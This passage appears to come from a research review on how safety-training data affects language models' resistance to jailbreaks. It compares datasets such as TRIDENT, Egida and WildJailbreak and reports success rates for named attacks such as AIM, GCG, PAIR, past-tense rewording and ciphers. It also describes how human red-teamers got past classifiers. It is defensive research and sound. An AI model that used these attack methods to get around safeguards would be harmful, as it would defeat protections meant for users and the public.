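A model can stop failing a test long before it is safe. Before any DPO, the Qwen model complied with only 6.1% of plain harmful requests, but a role-play attack called AIM succeeded 83.3% of the time. DPO on the 5,406 filtered pairs reduced these rates to 0% and 1.3%. Plain requests alone could have shown an improvement of at most about six percentage points, however many safety examples were added, while the AIM success rate fell by 82 points.

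Small test sets make it harder to tell low failure rates apart. If a model refuses all 100 prompts in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and the test can't show whether it is 3% or 0.3%.

The scale of the graph can also make a curve look flat when it isn't. Suppose every doubling of the data removes a quarter of the remaining failures. After five doublings, an ASR of 60% falls to about 14%, and an ASR of 6% falls to about 1.4%. Both fall by the same proportion, but the second curve looks almost flat when they are plotted on the same linear axis.

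Something like this happened with WildJailbreak. Between 2,000 and 60,000 examples, the ASR fell by 19 points on the DAN attacks and only 4 points on plain requests, but these were reductions by factors of 2.4 and 2.8 respectively. The factor for plain requests is very imprecise because it comes from a drop from 11 failures to 4, but it gives no reason to think that extra data had stopped helping there.

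A curve that flattens well above zero needs a different explanation. In WildJailbreak, when training used only plain examples, increasing their number from 2,000 to 60,000 cut the ASR on disguised requests from 64% to 57%. Many failures remained, but the examples evidently didn't teach the model much about disguises. With CAA and probe-based steering, the training method is the more likely limit, since DPO training on the same pairs taught the model a great deal.

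### More examples also mean more training

Guan and colleagues point out a confound in their curves. They kept the training recipe fixed, so larger datasets generally meant more training steps and more computation. Their experiment measures what a developer would get from a larger dataset in practice, but it doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the extra training.

DPO training made two passes through the data and updated the Qwen model once for every 256 pairs. This implies about two updates with 100 pairs, compared with about 42 for the 5,406 filtered pairs and about 490 for the full data. The model may therefore have failed to improve at 100 and 200 pairs only because it had hardly been trained. A fairer test would repeat the 100 pairs until the model had received as many updates as in the largest run.

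Extra updates can't fully explain the results, however, because the filtered pairs beat the full data with less than a tenth as many updates. They also did better at every matched size, where the number of updates was about the same.

The problem is smaller in the SFT studies because most of their training data was general. Bianchi and colleagues' largest mixture allowed about 10% more updates than 20,000 general instructions alone, and the largest of the nine WildJailbreak mixtures in the table allowed about 40% more than the smallest. But each added safety example still gave the model more practice at refusing, so these studies don't fully separate the effect of the examples' content from the effect of the amount of practice either.

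Adding safety examples also raises their share of the training mixture, which went from 0.5% to 9% in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment and from 1% to 29% in the WildJailbreak one. If refusal competes with the habit of complying, the share might matter more than the count. One WildJailbreak series used twice as much general data as the other, which allows a rough check. With 20,000 safety examples, the ASR on WildJailbreak's attacks was 4.6% with 150,000 general examples and 4.3% with 300,000. With 40,000 safety examples, it was 4.5% and 3.5%. Doubling the general data did not raise the ASR on this test, although failures on plain requests rose slightly.

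General data seems to reduce robustness more when it comes after safety training. Guan and colleagues took the Qwen model trained on the filtered pairs and fine-tuned it on 20,000 harmless instructions. Its ASR rose from 0.3% to 17% under refusal suppression and from 1.3% to 41% under AIM. Further training may therefore undo the robustness measured at the end of a dose-response curve.

Finally, coverage usually rises with the number of examples too, so every one of these curves could be partly a coverage curve.

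## With the number of examples fixed, does variety help?

The two most direct attempts to separate variety from quantity, both from 2025, reached different conclusions. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on sets of TRIDENT examples that differed in phrasing, harm category or attack style, and concluded that every kind of variety made the model safer. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* varied the number of topics and attack styles in the Egida dataset, and concluded that variety helps a little but quantity matters more.

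### How TRIDENT writes its requests

Wu and colleagues started from 14 harm domains taken from Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The domains include violent crimes, defamation and the abuse of code interpreters. For each domain, they used an 8-billion-parameter model without the usual refusals to generate scenarios, and then people who might appear in them, each with an occupation, a personality and a life history.

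The same model then generated personas connected to the first ones. For example, it connected a charismatic hacker to a reclusive developer who builds phishing tools. Wu and colleagues based this step on the "six degrees of separation" idea and hoped that long enough chains of acquaintances would lead to harms outside the original 14 domains. Finally, the model wrote harmful requests in the voice of each persona.

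Llama Guard removed requests it classified as harmless, and a second filter removed those that shared too much wording with earlier ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe answers from a template with instructions to name the harm, show empathy and suggest something better. The resulting dataset, TRIDENT-CORE, pairs 26,311 undisguised requests with answers.

To make TRIDENT-EDGE, the researchers disguised the same requests in six ways: a cipher, a wrapper of computer code, translation into a less common language, the past tense, persona modulation, and ReNeLLM, which mixes paraphrase, restructuring and misspelling. They picked one version at random and kept it if it got past Llama 3.1 8B. TRIDENT-EDGE has 18,773 examples.

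The main experiments all start from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had pretrained but not taught to refuse. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. By this strict standard, the model had an ASR of just 19% on HarmBench before any safety training. Some attacks probably failed because the model was incompetent, since Wu and colleagues noticed that it often wandered off the subject or repeated the question.

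### Varied phrasing

Wu and colleagues made two versions of TRIDENT-CORE with less varied phrasing. For one, they selected requests that shared a lot of wording. For the other, they had a model rewrite the requests in simpler vocabulary. They cut both versions and the original to 3,000 examples each. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Test | No safety training | Repetitive requests | Simplified requests | Original requests |
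|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19 | 18 | 20 | 13 |
| XSTest | 29 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| AdvBench | 31 | 23 | 27 | 14 |
| BaseBench | 18 | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| CoreBench | 31 | 23 | 19 | 12 |
| StrongREJECT | 25 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35 | 23 | 19 | 14 |

The original requests did best on all seven tests, with an average ASR of 12% against 19% for each of the others. However, the seven results in each column come from a single model, so they are not independent confirmations. CoreBench also consists of TRIDENT-CORE requests, which gives the original set an advantage on that test.

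Both altered versions change more than phrasing. Requests that share a lot of wording probably share subjects too, so the repetitive set may cover fewer harms. A model that simplifies a request can also drop the details that made it dangerous, which makes the training example less useful.

The HarmBench row is odd because training on 3,000 safety examples with less varied phrasing left the ASR almost unchanged. Repetitive phrasing can't be the whole reason. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues cut six existing datasets to 3,000 examples each and trained the same base model on each one. AART had the most repetitive phrasing of the seven datasets they measured, yet the model trained on it had a HarmBench ASR of 2%.

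AART and AttaQ, another narrow dataset, provide a check on the phrasing result. GPT-4o-mini wrote their answers from the same template as TRIDENT-CORE's, so they differ from it mainly in their requests. Four tests seem to have the same form in both experiments, because the untrained model scores the same on them. One of them, BaseBench, takes some of its requests from AART and AttaQ, which would favor those sets, so the table gives the ASR in percent on only the other three, along with the effective number of harm categories.

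| Training set (3,000 examples) | Effective categories | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | SC-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-CORE | 74 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| AART | 37 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| AttaQ | 34 | 1 | 7 | 16 |

TRIDENT-CORE is more varied than AART and AttaQ in both wording and harms, but the narrower sets clearly beat it on HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The HarmBench gap is about twice as large as the one between the original and altered versions of TRIDENT-CORE. Something other than variety therefore made a bigger difference here, perhaps that AART's and AttaQ's requests resemble HarmBench's more closely.

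### More harm categories

To test variety in harm categories, Wu and colleagues trained one model on examples from only the first two of 14 domains, violent and non-violent crimes, and another on a random sample from all 14. They used only requests of 20 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) to limit differences in phrasing. They then tested both models on TRIDENT-CORE requests from each domain in turn.

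Both sets made the model safer in general. The two-domain model did somewhat better on violent and non-violent crimes but worse in the other 12 domains. With the number of examples fixed, there was therefore a trade-off between protecting well against a few harms and protecting against many, as the coverage view predicts. But the narrow set also gave some protection against harms it didn't contain, so refusal generalized to a degree.

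The "narrow" set was fairly broad, which may have reduced the difference. Violent and non-violent crimes account for 23 of Wu and colleagues' 100 detailed categories, from animal abuse to insider trading. In their plot of the request embeddings, these two domains also covered more of the space than the others. A set limited to one kind of fraud would be a harder test of how far refusal generalizes.

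Wu and colleagues report that the phrasing sets have 3,000 examples each, but they don't give sizes for the harm-category sets. The sizes probably match, since the comparison would make little sense otherwise.

### Mixed attack styles

The attack-style comparison has the cleanest design. Wu and colleagues took a sample of TRIDENT-CORE requests and made one training set by rewriting them in the past tense and another by disguising them with ReNeLLM. The mixed set consists of the TRIDENT-EDGE examples built on the same requests. The three sets should match in size and in the harms they cover, and differ only in their disguises. The table again gives the ASR in percent.

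| Test | No safety training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| XSTest, in the past tense | 41 | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| AdvBench, with persona modulation | 44 | 49 | 36 | 9 |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35 | 23 | 8 | 8 |
| StrongREJECT | 25 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| DAN | 49 | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| JailbreakV | 45 | 28 | 24 | 19 |

Training on the mixed set gives the best result on every test except SC-Safety, where it ties for first. Its average attack success rate is 10%, compared with 20% for the ReNeLLM set and 24% for the past-tense set.

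The largest gap is on AdvBench, where the researchers disguised the test requests with persona modulation. The mixed set includes that style among its six, but neither single-style set does. The result is good evidence that a model resists an attack better after training on examples of it, but it is not evidence about unseen attacks. The XSTest requests were in the past tense, which is also one of the mixed set's styles. Without these two tests, the averages are 12% for the mixed set, 17% for the ReNeLLM set and 21% for the past-tense set. The mixed set still does best, but its lead over ReNeLLM is half as large.

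The XSTest result is hard to explain by coverage. Every request in the past-tense set was in the tested style, compared with only some in the mixed set. If robustness depended on covering that style, training on the past-tense set should have worked at least as well. Instead, the attack success rate was 12% with the past-tense set and 3% with the mixed set. Either some other property of the mixed set helped, or the measurement is off.

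The way ASR was measured may partly explain this. Three language-processing professionals also judged answers from the model trained on TRIDENT-EDGE and found an ASR of 9% on this test. They did not judge the single-style models, so there is no human-judged figure to compare with the 12%.

### Harder examples as well as more varied ones

The mixed set also seems to contain harder examples. Its disguised prompts were included only if they jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B, and Wu and colleagues describe no such filter for the single-style sets. The model may therefore have already handled many of the past-tense and ReNeLLM training prompts safely, and it would learn less from those.

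Another of their experiments shows how much the filter matters. They attacked several models with TRIDENT-CORE requests in each of the six disguises, and then with TRIDENT-EDGE. Against Llama 3 8B, the individual disguises had ASRs between 27% and 42%, averaging 34%, while TRIDENT-EDGE had 81%. Most of that increase must come from keeping the prompts that worked, although Wu and colleagues credit the mixture of disguises. Each TRIDENT-EDGE prompt uses only one of the six, so an unfiltered mixture should succeed at about the average rate of its parts.

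The effect also appears with models that were not used in the filtering. Against GPT-4o-mini, the six disguises averaged 7% and TRIDENT-EDGE reached 32%. The attack-style comparison therefore changed variety and difficulty together, so their effects can't be separated. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to the past-tense and ReNeLLM prompts.

Comparisons with WildJailbreak give a similar result. Wu and colleagues found that its attack tactics are about as varied as TRIDENT-EDGE's. With 3,000 training examples from each, TRIDENT-EDGE still had the lower average ASR over seven tests (7% against 10%). In a partial repeat on Gemma 7B, the difference was large on AdvBench (31% against 71%) but small on JailbreakV (24% against 26%). Two datasets of similar size and tactical variety can apparently give very different protection.

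Some of the differences could also be due to chance, because Wu and colleagues report a single result for each training set and test. When Chang and colleagues repeated the same safety training on the same pretrained model with the examples in a new order, the two copies failed on nearly the same jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates on individual prompts. All the models in Wu and colleagues' three comparisons share a pretrained model, which removes a large source of noise. But the overall ASR, which the comparisons rely on, can still differ between copies, so random variation could explain differences of a few points, though probably not a drop from 36% to 9%.

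The DAN and JailbreakV rows are the best evidence in the table that variety helps against attacks outside the six training styles. The mixed set leads the better single-style set by 6 points on one and 5 on the other. These gains are modest, and the difficulty filter could explain them.

### The design of Egida

To build Egida, researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, removed near-duplicates and labeled each request by hand with one or more of 27 topics. They then applied 20 attack styles, most of them fixed templates, such as a nested fiction or a demand to answer only in short words. Together with the undisguised originals, this gave 61,830 prompts, about 21 for each request.

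Unlike Wu and colleagues, they kept the training and test material separate. The six broad training topics included cybercrime, violent crime and hate, while the test topics were weapons and illegal substances, non-violent crime, and health. They also split the attack styles, using 11 for training and 9 for testing.

The training and test styles are not fully separate, because both include variants of ReNeLLM. The training set has two that hide a request in LaTeX or Python code, and the test set has one that uses a teaching scene. Seven of the nine test styles are variants of a single attack generator, FuzzLLM, so an average over styles depends mostly on how well the model resists FuzzLLM attacks.

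The team used four models whose developers had already trained them to be safe, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). They ran the training prompts through each model and kept the ones that drew an unsafe answer. For each of these prompts, they made a DPO pair with the model's unsafe answer as the rejected response and a safe answer from Mistral 7B or Phi-3 as the preferred one. This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model.

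### Volume in Egida

Training on all the available pairs cut the ASR by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the small Qwen model, which improved at a roughly constant rate. After about 1,000 pairs, the small Llama model was safer than the large Qwen one, although it has about a ninth as many parameters. Training cost an estimated $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

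The gains appeared on topics and attack styles that the DPO training had not included. They were similar across topics but differed a lot between styles, and the styles that remained most effective varied from model to model, even within a family. Chang and colleagues found similar variation in a more controlled experiment. They gave the same safety training to models that another team had pretrained in separate runs on the same data, then tried 91 attack templates on each. The same template worked best against both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. A result about attack styles on one model may therefore not hold for another, which gives Egida an advantage because it used four models, while TRIDENT's ablations used one.

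More data also made some models refuse more harmless prompts. With nearly 4,000 pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused more than 20% of harmless prompts written to look harmful. The other three models' refusal rates stayed roughly stable up to the full Egida set. When the researchers added other datasets and trained the small Llama model on 50,000 examples, it refused 35% of the prompts in the standard over-refusal test and 70% of those in a harder version.

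### Variety in Egida

The team trained models on data from 1, 2, 4 or 6 topics, and from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 attack styles. (The team lists only 11 training attacks, so the twelfth style is probably the undisguised request.) More variety lowered the ASR in some cases but "not significantly", and the number of examples had a stronger effect. The team notes that this conflicts with earlier work by the HarmBench researchers.

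It is unclear whether this comparison was size-matched, because the paper never states that the subsets were equal in size. The captions of its additional graphs describe training on "an increasing number of samples, obtained from an increasing number of topics", with the same wording for styles. The team probably varied the sample count separately at each level of variety, since otherwise it could hardly tell whether sample count or variety mattered more. But the wording would also fit an experiment in which both rose together. The paper also mentions no statistical test, so "not significantly" may only mean "not by much".

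Even if the sizes did match, the available data limited what the experiment could find. Each model's complete set had between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs, an average of about 180 to 530 for each of the 12 styles. Styles that fool a model more often would contribute more, but a typical one-style subset could have only a few hundred pairs. Most of the improvement in the volume curve took about 2,000 pairs, so a fair comparison between 1 style and 12 would have had to use much smaller sets.

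The two small models updated their weights once for every 8 pairs and the two large ones once for every 64, so one pass through 530 pairs is about 66 updates for a small model and 8 for a large one. After so little training, a varied set and a narrow one might perform alike even if variety matters a lot with larger training sets.

Adding template styles can also reduce the number of different requests in a fixed-size training set. Suppose a pool holds 1,200 requests, each disguised in 12 styles, for 14,400 prompts in total. A set of 1,200 prompts in a single style contains every request once, but a random set of 1,200 prompts from all 12 styles contains only about 780 different requests, because some appear in more than one style. Any benefit from the added styles is therefore partly offset by the loss of variety in requests. New styles also add no new answers to learn from, because every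 disguised version of a request has the same safe answer.

### What could reconcile the two results?

The most convincing explanation for the disagreement over attack styles is that the training examples differed in difficulty. Egida's training prompts had all succeeded against the model they were used to train, whether the subset contained 1 style or 12. In TRIDENT, apparently only the mixed set had been filtered for this. If the benefit comes from hard examples, TRIDENT's mixed set should do best and Egida's varied subsets should have no advantage, which is roughly what the two teams found.

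Difficulty does not explain the phrasing result, because none of those three sets went through the filter. Egida doesn't contradict that result, since the team varied topics and styles but not phrasing.

The two papers also test different benefits of variety. Egida's training data by design covers almost none of the kinds of harm and attack in its test, whether it includes 1 training style or 12. Its experiment therefore can't show the simplest benefit of variety, which is that a broader training set is more likely to include the next attack. It tests the more ambitious claim that training on many styles teaches a general skill that works on others. TRIDENT mostly tests the simpler benefit, because its harm-category comparison used domains from the broad training set, and the largest gap in its attack-style comparison came from a style in the mixed set. Both teams could be right if coverage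 helps a great deal against known attacks but variety does little against new ones.

The starting models also differed. Wu and colleagues' base model had to learn refusal almost entirely from 3,000 examples. The Egida models had already learned it in their developers' training, probably from far more varied data, so a narrow set of new pairs might be enough to strengthen it. TRIDENT's results give an idea of how much such training helps, with an ASR on TRIDENT-EDGE prompts of 85% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 31% for the chat version. Variety should matter more for a model that hasn't already learned to refuse, but testing this would require training both versions on the same subsets.

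The training methods might also contribute. Unlike SFT, DPO also makes an unsafe answer less likely, and in Egida's case the model itself had written that answer. Unsafe answers probably look much alike whatever style of jailbreak disguises the request, with an agreement to help followed by instructions. Learning to avoid them under one style might then carry over to others, so DPO would need fewer styles. This is a conjecture, since neither team trained with both methods on the same subsets.

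Finally, the teams measured different things. Wu and colleagues counted only answers with the maximum harm score, so a training set that merely moved every such answer from a 5 to a 4 would appear completely successful. Their human judges' ratings also differed sharply from GPT-4o-mini's in places. On TRIDENT-EDGE prompts, the untrained model's ASR was 85% when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and 41% when humans did. With human judges, TRIDENT-EDGE's average lead over WildJailbreak shrinks from about 3 points to 2.

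The Egida team used Llama Guard 3 as the judge and counted every answer it labeled unsafe. In a check of 1,000 answers, it agreed with individual human raters about 78% of the time, excluding cases the raters found uncertain. The raters agreed with each other no more often, so the judge is reasonable, but its labels are still very noisy. That noise could hide a small effect of variety more easily than the 10-to-30-point effect of volume.

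*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models against five families of attack and found that the ranking of the models depended on the measure of success. A ranking of training sets could also depend on the measure, especially when their scores differ by only a few points.

### Newer comparisons

Later studies mostly favor variety, but few of them hold the number of examples fixed. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* reports an attack success rate of 24% after training on a varied collection of a model's unsafe answers, against 36% and 41% for less varied collections, but the method that found more varied failures generally found more failures too. In *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), a model trained on one generator's highly varied attacks resisted a narrower generator's attacks much better than a model trained on the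 narrower attacks resisted the varied ones. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* found that adding three more kinds of jailbreak to its training set improved resistance to two unseen kinds, but this also enlarged the set from 63,000 to 80,000 examples.

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how few examples can be enough with a very different method. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small controller to strengthen or weaken some of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The smallest training set had 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones: 5 plain requests, 5 jailbreaks written by people and 5 from GCG, an attack that adds a computer-optimized string of characters to a request.

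The researchers then tested the models on 2,115 new harmful prompts from nine kinds of attack, six of them absent from training. The rejection rate rose from 87% to nearly 100% for Llama 3.1 and from 43% to 92% for OpenChat 3.5. Without a narrower training set for comparison, we can't tell how much the mixture of three kinds contributed. But the controller has only about 10,000 trainable parameters and relies on the model's existing ability to refuse, so the result fits the idea that a model with earlier safety training needs few new examples.

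Obidov and colleagues also used the same 30 examples for ordinary SFT. The resulting Llama model rejected 98.7% of the attacks but answered only 4.4% of harmless everyday requests. Any comparison between varied and narrow sets therefore needs to measure over-refusal as well as ASR, because a narrow set can achieve a low ASR by teaching the model to refuse almost everything.

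## Does training on some attack styles protect against others?

Training a model against one attack style usually makes some other styles less effective, but others still work almost as well as before. The clearest evidence comes from models trained on a single style, because any resistance to other styles must carry over from that training.

### One attack in training, many in the test

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against GCG, the optimized-string attack. Their method, R2D2, kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. In each of 500 rounds, GCG adjusted 8 of them to work better against the current version of the model. Training then made the model more likely to answer those prompts with a stock refusal and less likely to give the compliant reply that GCG was optimizing for. Every 50 rounds, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep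 it varied. In total, the model trained on attack prompts about 4,000 times, and all the prompts were in the same style.

The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which other researchers built from a Mistral model without this training. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on HarmBench's 200 standard requests.

| Attack | How it works | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | plain request | 83.0 | 1.0 |
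| GCG | optimized string of characters | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| Human jailbreaks | templates written by people | 83.4 | 5.2 |
| AutoDAN | automatic search starting from human templates | 97.5 | 10.5 |
| PAP | persuasion | 31.1 | 20.7 |
| PAIR | a second model keeps rewriting the request | 70.0 | 57.5 |
| TAP, transferred | TAP prompts written for a different model | 88.4 | 66.8 |
| TAP | a branching version of PAIR | 83.0 | 76.5 |

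Zephyr answered 83% of plain harmful requests, so it had hardly learned to refuse. Some of R2D2's advantage may therefore come from ordinary refusal, which a few thousand plain safety examples could also have taught.

The protection extended to human jailbreaks and AutoDAN, although neither looks like GCG's strings of gibberish, but it barely extended to PAIR and TAP. Those two attacks reword the request and adapt to the model they are attacking. The rewording probably matters more, because TAP prompts written for a different model still worked 67% of the time. Human templates and AutoDAN mostly add text around the request and leave its wording recognizable.

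The form of the request mattered too. HarmBench has another 100 requests that come with a passage of background text, and R2D2 answered 48% of these even when they were not disguised. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several diverse attacks to generalize.

A much simpler rewriting defeats R2D2 almost completely. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as a success if any of them got an unsafe answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate rose from 23% to 98% for R2D2, from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against GPT-4o, one rewording was enough 57% of the time.

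OpenAI had evidently made progress against older attacks. Strings produced by GCG, a sophisticated attack, jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo on 47% of requests and GPT-4o on only 1%. Under the same judge, however, the success rate of a trivial attack, rewording requests in the past tense, rose from 47% to 65% between those two models.

Questions in the future tense worked less well than questions in the past tense, with an ASR of 61% against GPT-4o and 5% against Claude, so a change of tense alone can't explain the attack's success. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. The attack also worked better for hacking and fraud than for harassment and sexual content, perhaps because a few telltale words are enough to trigger a refusal on the last two subjects.

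### Closing a known gap

Once developers know about a gap like this, they can close it with very few examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal. They mixed these examples with different amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the model on 50 other requests.

| Refusals as a share of the mixture | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
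|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mixture had 394 safety examples, and these were equally diverse across mixtures. Only the amount of ordinary conversation changed, from about 19,000 examples in the 2% mixture to about 900 in the 30% one. That change alone raised over-refusal from 6% to 61%, which supports the suspicion that the share of refusals in the training data can matter as much as their number. The experiment shows only that the model learned to resist the attack style in its training set, so a model that refuses past-tense questions could still be vulnerable to a new rewording.

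In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection developers can get from a single observed attack. They trained an input classifier, a separate model that reads each prompt and blocks suspected jailbreaks, rather than changing the chat models. For each of six attack styles, they varied the number of successful prompts, or seeds, available to the defense. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then made 1,000 attempts per style to write similar prompts aimed at a range of harms. They trained the classifier on the seeds, these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.

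The test included familiar attacks and unfamiliar versions of the same styles. In the cipher style, for example, the training prompts used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the unfamiliar ones used Morse code. With one seed per style, the ASR fell by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on unfamiliar ones, averaged across three chat models. More seeds generally lowered both rates across the defenses, but the unfamiliar attacks usually remained more successful. A filter that matched patterns in the text cut the ASR of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but it lost much more of its effect on unfamiliar ones.

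The number of variants had a large effect on the classifier. With one seed per style and no variants, its average ASR over familiar and unfamiliar attacks together was 12%. With 1,000 attempts per style, it was about 1.3%. This was a size-matched comparison, because the researchers repeated the smaller sets until they were as large as the full one. Repeating a seed a thousand times therefore gave much less protection than a thousand attempts at something similar, even though some of those attempts were useless. (One variant that was supposed to ask for bomb instructions asked instead for a device to warn the community of an emergency.)

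The variants made the wording and harms within each style more diverse but added no new styles. All six styles were in the training set, so the unfamiliar attacks were new versions of known styles. Testing on them was closer to training on Caesar cipher and testing on Morse code than to training on GCG and testing on PAIR.

### Why plain and disguised examples can't replace each other

The largest difference within a safety dataset may be between plain and disguised requests. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* tested its effect by training Llama 2 7B on different parts of WildJailbreak, together with 300,000 general examples. The full version had 50,000 examples of each of the dataset's four types (plain and disguised harmful requests, and harmless lookalikes of each). The columns below give the ASR (%) on the same three tests as the paper's dose-response experiment, then the percentage of harmless disguised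 prompts that the model refused.

| Safety examples in training | Plain requests | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless disguised prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain, harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 2.0 |
| Plain, with lookalikes | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
| Disguised, with lookalikes | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
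| Plain and disguised, harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

Training on plain examples almost eliminated failures on plain requests but, as in the dose-response experiment, did little against disguised ones. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak's attacks was 57.5%, compared with 1.7% for the full mixture. Disguised requests often succeeded because the model had learned to refuse requests that were openly harmful.

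More surprisingly, disguised examples didn't protect well against plain requests, which seem easier to refuse. A model trained on disguised examples and their lookalikes still answered 20.8% of plain harmful requests, against 3.1% for one trained on the full mixture. This is probably because WildJailbreak's disguised prompts are long and use two to seven tactics each, while a short, direct request looks more like the general training data, which taught the model to follow instructions.

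Training on only some of the types probably also made the safety dataset smaller, but size can't explain these gaps. In the dose-response experiment, 2,000 examples spread over all four types brought both ASRs below 10%. The models trained on only plain or only disguised examples were presumably given about 50 times as many, and each did far worse on the kind of request missing from its safety data.

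The harmless lookalikes were meant to prevent over-refusal, and among models trained on disguised prompts alone, adding them cut refusals of harmless disguised prompts from 54.8% to 2.8%. It also cut the ASR on DAN attacks from 44.3% to 16.0%. Without lookalikes, a model can score well in training by refusing anything that resembles a WildJailbreak disguise, which helps little against a different set of disguises. When harmless prompts carry the same disguises, the model has to learn to find the harmful request underneath, and that skill transfers to other disguises. So attack examples may transfer partly because of the harmless examples that accompany them.

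Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found something similar at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to recognize help with chemical weapons, using synthetic data about both forbidden topics and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. Including the permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40% at a fixed rate of false alarms, even though the training set already contained other harmless text. Some of that gain comes from holding the false-alarm rate fixed, because a classifier that confuses chemistry homework with weapons needs a more lenient threshold to meet that rate, which lets more attacks through.

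### Attack styles held out on purpose

Sharma and colleagues also changed the amount of data and the variety of disguises separately, which few teams have done. One of their classifiers reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. They diversified the training data with transformations such as translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these.

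In one experiment, classifiers were trained on subsets of the data, and those trained on larger subsets were substantially more robust. In another, the amount of data was held at a quarter of the full set while the number of transformations was increased, which generally made the classifiers more robust too. The second experiment is good evidence that more varied transformations help when quantity is fixed. The first is weaker evidence that quantity alone helps, because a larger subset probably also contains more combinations of topic and transformation.

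The researchers tested the system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from the training data, including some designed specifically to get past classifiers. They report that the guarded system blocked more than 95% of these held-out attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14%. Protection transferred to new attacks much better than it did with R2D2, but the task was also narrower. All the attacks sought answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, so the classifiers could learn to recognize that one subject however a request was disguised. The researchers also used their jailbreak collection to set the classifiers' thresholds, which may have slightly inflated the result.

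Checking the model's answer probably helps too, since the answer to a successful attack has to contain the dangerous information in some form, whatever the prompt looked like. In an earlier test on a sample of prompts from human attackers, the attack success rate was about 14% with Claude's safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers.

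Those human attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found one method that drew detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for real use. The more successful attackers mostly reworded their questions to sound harmless, or drew out very long answers that scored well with the automatic grader. No successful attempt used a well-known universal jailbreak. As with R2D2, rewording the request worked better than wrapping it in a template.

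New attack styles can still defeat models that earlier training has hardened. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to extract ideas from jailbreak papers, then trained an attacker model to look for new strategies. After one round of training, its attacks succeeded 73% of the time on one hardened model and 57% of the time when transferred to another. The paper proposes continuing to train a defender against whatever the attacker finds, which amounts to expanding coverage indefinitely.

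Egida's gains on new attack styles varied a lot, and such mixed results are typical of this literature. How far protection extends seems to depend on which styles are used for training and which for testing, possibly because of how models represent attacks internally.

### Shared and separate weaknesses inside the model

If all jailbreaks exploited the same internal weakness, training against one would protect against the rest. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found evidence for a partly shared weakness in four chat models. For each attack style *j*, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change that the disguise makes to the model's internal activity:

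**v***ⱼ* = average of (**a**(disguised request) − **a**(plain request)) over all requests

Here **a** is the activity in a middle layer at the last word-piece of the prompt. The vectors for different styles mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity near 0, so the styles have something in common. But at a similarity of 0.5, only a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so the styles could still differ a lot.

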